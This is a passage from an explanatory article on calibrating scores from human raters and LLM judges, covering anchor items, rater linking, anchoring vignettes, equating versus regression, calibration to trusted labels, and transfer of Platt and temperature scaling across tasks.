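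Test designers traditionally make the set of shared questions a miniature of the whole test. In *A Note on the Choice of an Anchor Test in Equating*, Sinharay, Haberman and colleagues (2012) found that in several theoretical models, scores on such a set don't have the highest possible correlation with scores on the full test. So calibration items probably don't need to match the dataset's exact mix of good and bad responses, as long as they cover its range.

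### Groups of raters with no link

A Rasch model can't compare groups of raters that share no responses, as in the earlier example of two examination centres, because its equation subtracts the rater's severity from the response's quality. Suppose raters A and B score only answers to prompt E, and raters C and D score only answers to prompt H. If we add 1 to the quality of every answer to H and 1 to the severity of both C and D, the two changes cancel in every rating. All the probabilities stay the same, so the model fits exactly as well as before.

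Software will usually still print a severity for each of the four raters. It may set the average severity in each group to zero, which amounts to assuming that the groups are equally strict. Good fit statistics don't support that assumption, because any other difference in strictness between the groups would fit equally well. Evaluators can find the problem before fitting a model by drawing a dot for each rater and a line between any two who have scored the same response. If the dots form separate groups with no lines between them, scores from different groups are not comparable. If all raters score the same calibration items, every pair is directly connected.

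### When raters read the shared item differently

Surveys in which people rate their own lives have no natural shared items, because each person rates something different. Benjamin and colleagues describe a solution that King, Murray, Salomon and Tandon proposed in 2004, in which respondents also rate hypothetical people in short written descriptions called anchoring vignettes. Suppose two people rate their own satisfaction with life at 7, but one gives the person in a vignette a 5 and the other gives the person in the same vignette an 8. The first respondent is then more satisfied than the person described, and the second is less satisfied.

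This works only if both respondents picture the same life. The economist Angus Deaton and others have objected that some people feel more empathy than others for the person described. They also object that people fill in missing details from their own lives, as they do with the written calibration questions described earlier. The correction would then treat a different reading of the vignette as a different use of the scale. Benjamin and colleagues' calibration questions about circles and lines avoid this objection, but they miss any habits specific to rating life satisfaction. Vignettes about life satisfaction would capture those habits, but with a greater risk of bias.

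Calibration items for AI evaluation have an advantage over vignettes because raters see the complete response and have fewer details to fill in, but they may still notice different things. If a calibration item contains a false claim, an expert might give it a 4 and a rater who misses the claim an 8. A mean offset based on that item would raise all of the expert's scores by 4 points, even for responses with no errors. Comparing scores item by item helps catch this problem. A gap of about 2 points on each of ten items looks like a difference in severity, while a gap of 6 on one item and none on the others looks like a disagreement about that item.

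### What calibration can't remove

Sunkavalli also compared three ways of calibrating each judge on 100 human-scored essays. The errors are averages over all 12 judges. The last two columns cover only Nova Lite at the pass mark of 600, and give percentages of all essays.

| Calibration | Typical error (points) | Passed by the human score, failed by the judge | Failed by the human score, passed by the judge |
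|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% |
| Mean offset | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Linear equating | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile equating | 178 | 14% | 14% |

Even with the offset, 26% of essays ended up on the wrong side of the pass mark. These errors go in different directions for different essays because the judge and the human disagree about which essays are better, so adding another constant would correct some errors and create others. Moses makes the same distinction for tests, where equating corrects for one edition being harder than another, but not for particular students finding particular questions unusually hard.

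The correlation between the judges and the human scores shows how much error any straight-line conversion has to leave. Linear regression predicts the human score with the smallest typical error by multiplying the slope in the linear equating formula by the correlation $r$:

$$y = \mu_Y + r\,\frac{\sigma_Y}{\sigma_X}\,(x - \mu_X).$$

Predicting human scores from a judge's scores by linear regression has a typical error of $\sigma_Y\sqrt{1 - r^2}$, where $\sigma_Y$ is the standard deviation of the human scores and $r$ is their correlation with the judge's scores. Here $\sigma_Y$ was about 180 points and $r$ averaged about .515 across judges, so the typical error is about 154 points. If the conversion instead matches the average and spread of the human scores, the typical error is $\sigma_Y\sqrt{2(1 - r)}$, or about 177 points.

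These two figures almost exactly match the results for linear and equipercentile equating. Sunkavalli attributes the poor result of equipercentile equating to overfitting, in which the conversion fit chance features of the 100 essays. But the calculation suggests that most of the extra error comes from matching the spread of the human scores when the correlation is only moderate. It also suggests that the study's linear method was in effect a regression, because the standard linear equating formula would also have produced an error of about 177.

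Regression gives the better guess for a single essay, but it makes the scores bunch around the average. With $r = .5$, an essay one standard deviation above the judge's average ends up only half a standard deviation above the human average after regression, but a full one after equating. Equating keeps the right number of high and low scores, which is why equipercentile equating produced equal shares of wrongful passes and fails (14% each). In Züfle and colleagues' study, where the judges' correlations with human ratings were at most .32, a regression line fitted to 32 random conversations increased the distance between the judges' and humans' score distributions from 0.70 to 0.77. Matching the average and standard deviation reduced it to 0.51.

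Averages over many essays are much easier to correct than individual scores. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 4.6 produced a false 133-point decline. Calibrating each version on 100 essays reduced this error to 0.1 points on average, and to less than about 13 points in 95% of cases.

### Calibrating a cheap judge to trusted labels

A small set of trusted labels can also correct a judge's estimates of overall system quality. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested this in *Causal Judge Evaluation* on five systems and nearly 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. GPT-4.1 nano scored every response, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, supplied the trusted labels. The experiment therefore shows how well one model's scores can be calibrated to another's, although the method is intended for use with human labels.

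The method fits a curve $f(S)$ to a sample of one system's responses that have both a judge score $S$ and a trusted label $Y$. The curve predicts the label and never falls as the score rises. The method then applies the curve to all the judge's scores and averages the results for each system. Calibration mainly corrected the level of the scores, reducing the typical error in a system's average from 0.083 to 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. The share of pairs of systems in the right order barely changed, from 90.9% to 91.8%, but reached 94.4% when the curve also accounted for response length.

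A curve fitted on one system may be wrong for another, so Landesberg and Narayan collect some trusted labels for each new system and test whether the average of $Y - f(S)$ is zero. The curve passed for a rerun of the original model, for the same model with different instructions and for a larger model. For a system set up to give unhelpful answers, the calibrated scores were too high by 0.31. In a separate test on programming tasks, they were too high by 0.065 when GPT-4o mini judged its own code.

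A calibration fitted on one system's answers can fail on another's, even if the judge applies the same standards to both. Suppose a judge gives a high score to 80% of good answers and 40% of bad ones. If half of the first system's answers are good, two-thirds of its high-scoring answers are good. If only a fifth of the second system's answers are good, that share falls to one-third. A curve fitted on the first system would put the second system's share at two-thirds, twice the true value.

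Landesberg and Narayan found the same effect when they estimated how often one chatbot answer beats another. In the data to be evaluated, the first answer won about 51% of the time. The estimates were 0.14 too low when it won only 30% of the time in the calibration sample, and 0.14 too high when it won 70%. Correcting for the judge's error rates on wins and losses kept the average bias below 0.007, because those rates don't depend on how often the first answer wins. But when the first answer won equally often in both sets, that method's typical error was 0.032, compared with 0.009 for the curve.

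They recommend 50 to 200 trusted labels for each check, which is enough to find a large failure but not a small one. In the public part of their data, which Sood reanalyzed, the labels had a standard deviation of 0.227 and a correlation of .39 with the judge's scores, so a prediction for one response would typically be off by about 0.21. The margin of error for an average is then about 0.06 with 50 labels and 0.03 with 200. A system could pass a check with 50 labels even if its average were 0.05 too high. A curve based on the score alone also can't separate responses with the same score, which were common in that sample.

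### Moving a calibration to another task

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether a calibration carries over between eight tasks, including arithmetic, summarization and programming. Eight small open models stated the probability that an answer was correct. The researchers corrected these probabilities on the scale of log-odds, where $\text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Platt scaling uses an offset and a multiplier,

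$$\text{logit}(p') = a\,\text{logit}(p) + b,$$

and temperature scaling uses only the multiplier, with $b = 0$. There were 448 combinations of a judge, a task used for calibration and a task used for testing. The table shows how often the correction made the probabilities less accurate than the judge's original ones.

| Correction | Labels used to fit it | Share made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 24 from another task | 34% |
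| Temperature scaling | 24 from another task | 13% |
| Platt scaling | 16 from the new task | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the new task | 9% |

The offset is probably the part that transfers badly, since it partly reflects how often answers to the original task were correct. For four somewhat larger judges, Platt scaling fitted on another task did harm in 55% of cases. All these rates are imprecise because each task had only 24 test answers. The 34%, for instance, could be anywhere from 18% to 48%.

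The difference in accuracy between the two tasks poorly predicted which transfers would fail. Its correlation with the change in error was .25 for one model's answers and .09 for another's, and neither was clearly different from zero. Afrin and Shihab also prove that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee good calibration on a new task from unlabelled data alone. Sixteen labels from the new task are more useful than a much larger calibration set from the wrong task. The study covers only right-or-wrong answers, so quality scores may need more labels.

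Calibration can make judges' score distributions similar on a new task without making the judges accurate. Züfle and colleagues applied the calibration from conversations between strangers to 200 calls in which a person asked a voice agent or a human agent to book or change a flight. The average distance between the judges' distributions of overall scores fell from 1.44 to 0.29. But using the best judge's scores to pick the call in which the agent had handled the task better was right 64.7% of the time, compared with 65.0% for always picking the shorter call. People agreed with one another 84.2% of the time. The human raters had only compared calls, so we can't tell from these data whether the calibrated scores were at the right level.

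Scores from different kinds of work can't be equated in the strict sense. According to Moses, equating requires, among other things, that both tests measure the same thing under the same conditions and with equally high reliability. *Module 10 Linking and Equating II IRT Methods* (2025) cites the measurement researcher William Angoff's view that a unique conversion between two tests makes sense only if they are parallel. Having the same raters score both poems and programs therefore links the raters but doesn't put the two tasks on a common scale.

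Linking and the three kinds of normalization therefore rest on different assumptions and suit different uses:

| Scheme | Assumption | What it removes | What it loses or leaves | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling the whole dataset | Scores from different raters and prompts are already comparable | Arbitrary units | Leaves all rater and prompt effects; hides trends if recalculated for each batch | Giving an algorithm rewards of a predictable size |
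| Normalizing within each rater | All raters' batches are equally good and equally varied | Severity and, with z-scores, spread | Loses real differences between batches | Crossed designs and large random batches |
| Normalizing within each prompt | Only differences between answers to the same prompt matter | The prompt's offset, and severity if one rater scores all its answers | Loses whether the answers are good or bad overall | Choosing the best answer; group-relative training |
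| Linking through shared items | Raters read the shared items alike and score other work in the same way | Severity and, with enough items, differences in spread | Leaves disagreement about individual responses and any bias the raters share | Comparing levels across raters or judge versions; pass marks, if the shared items have trusted labels |
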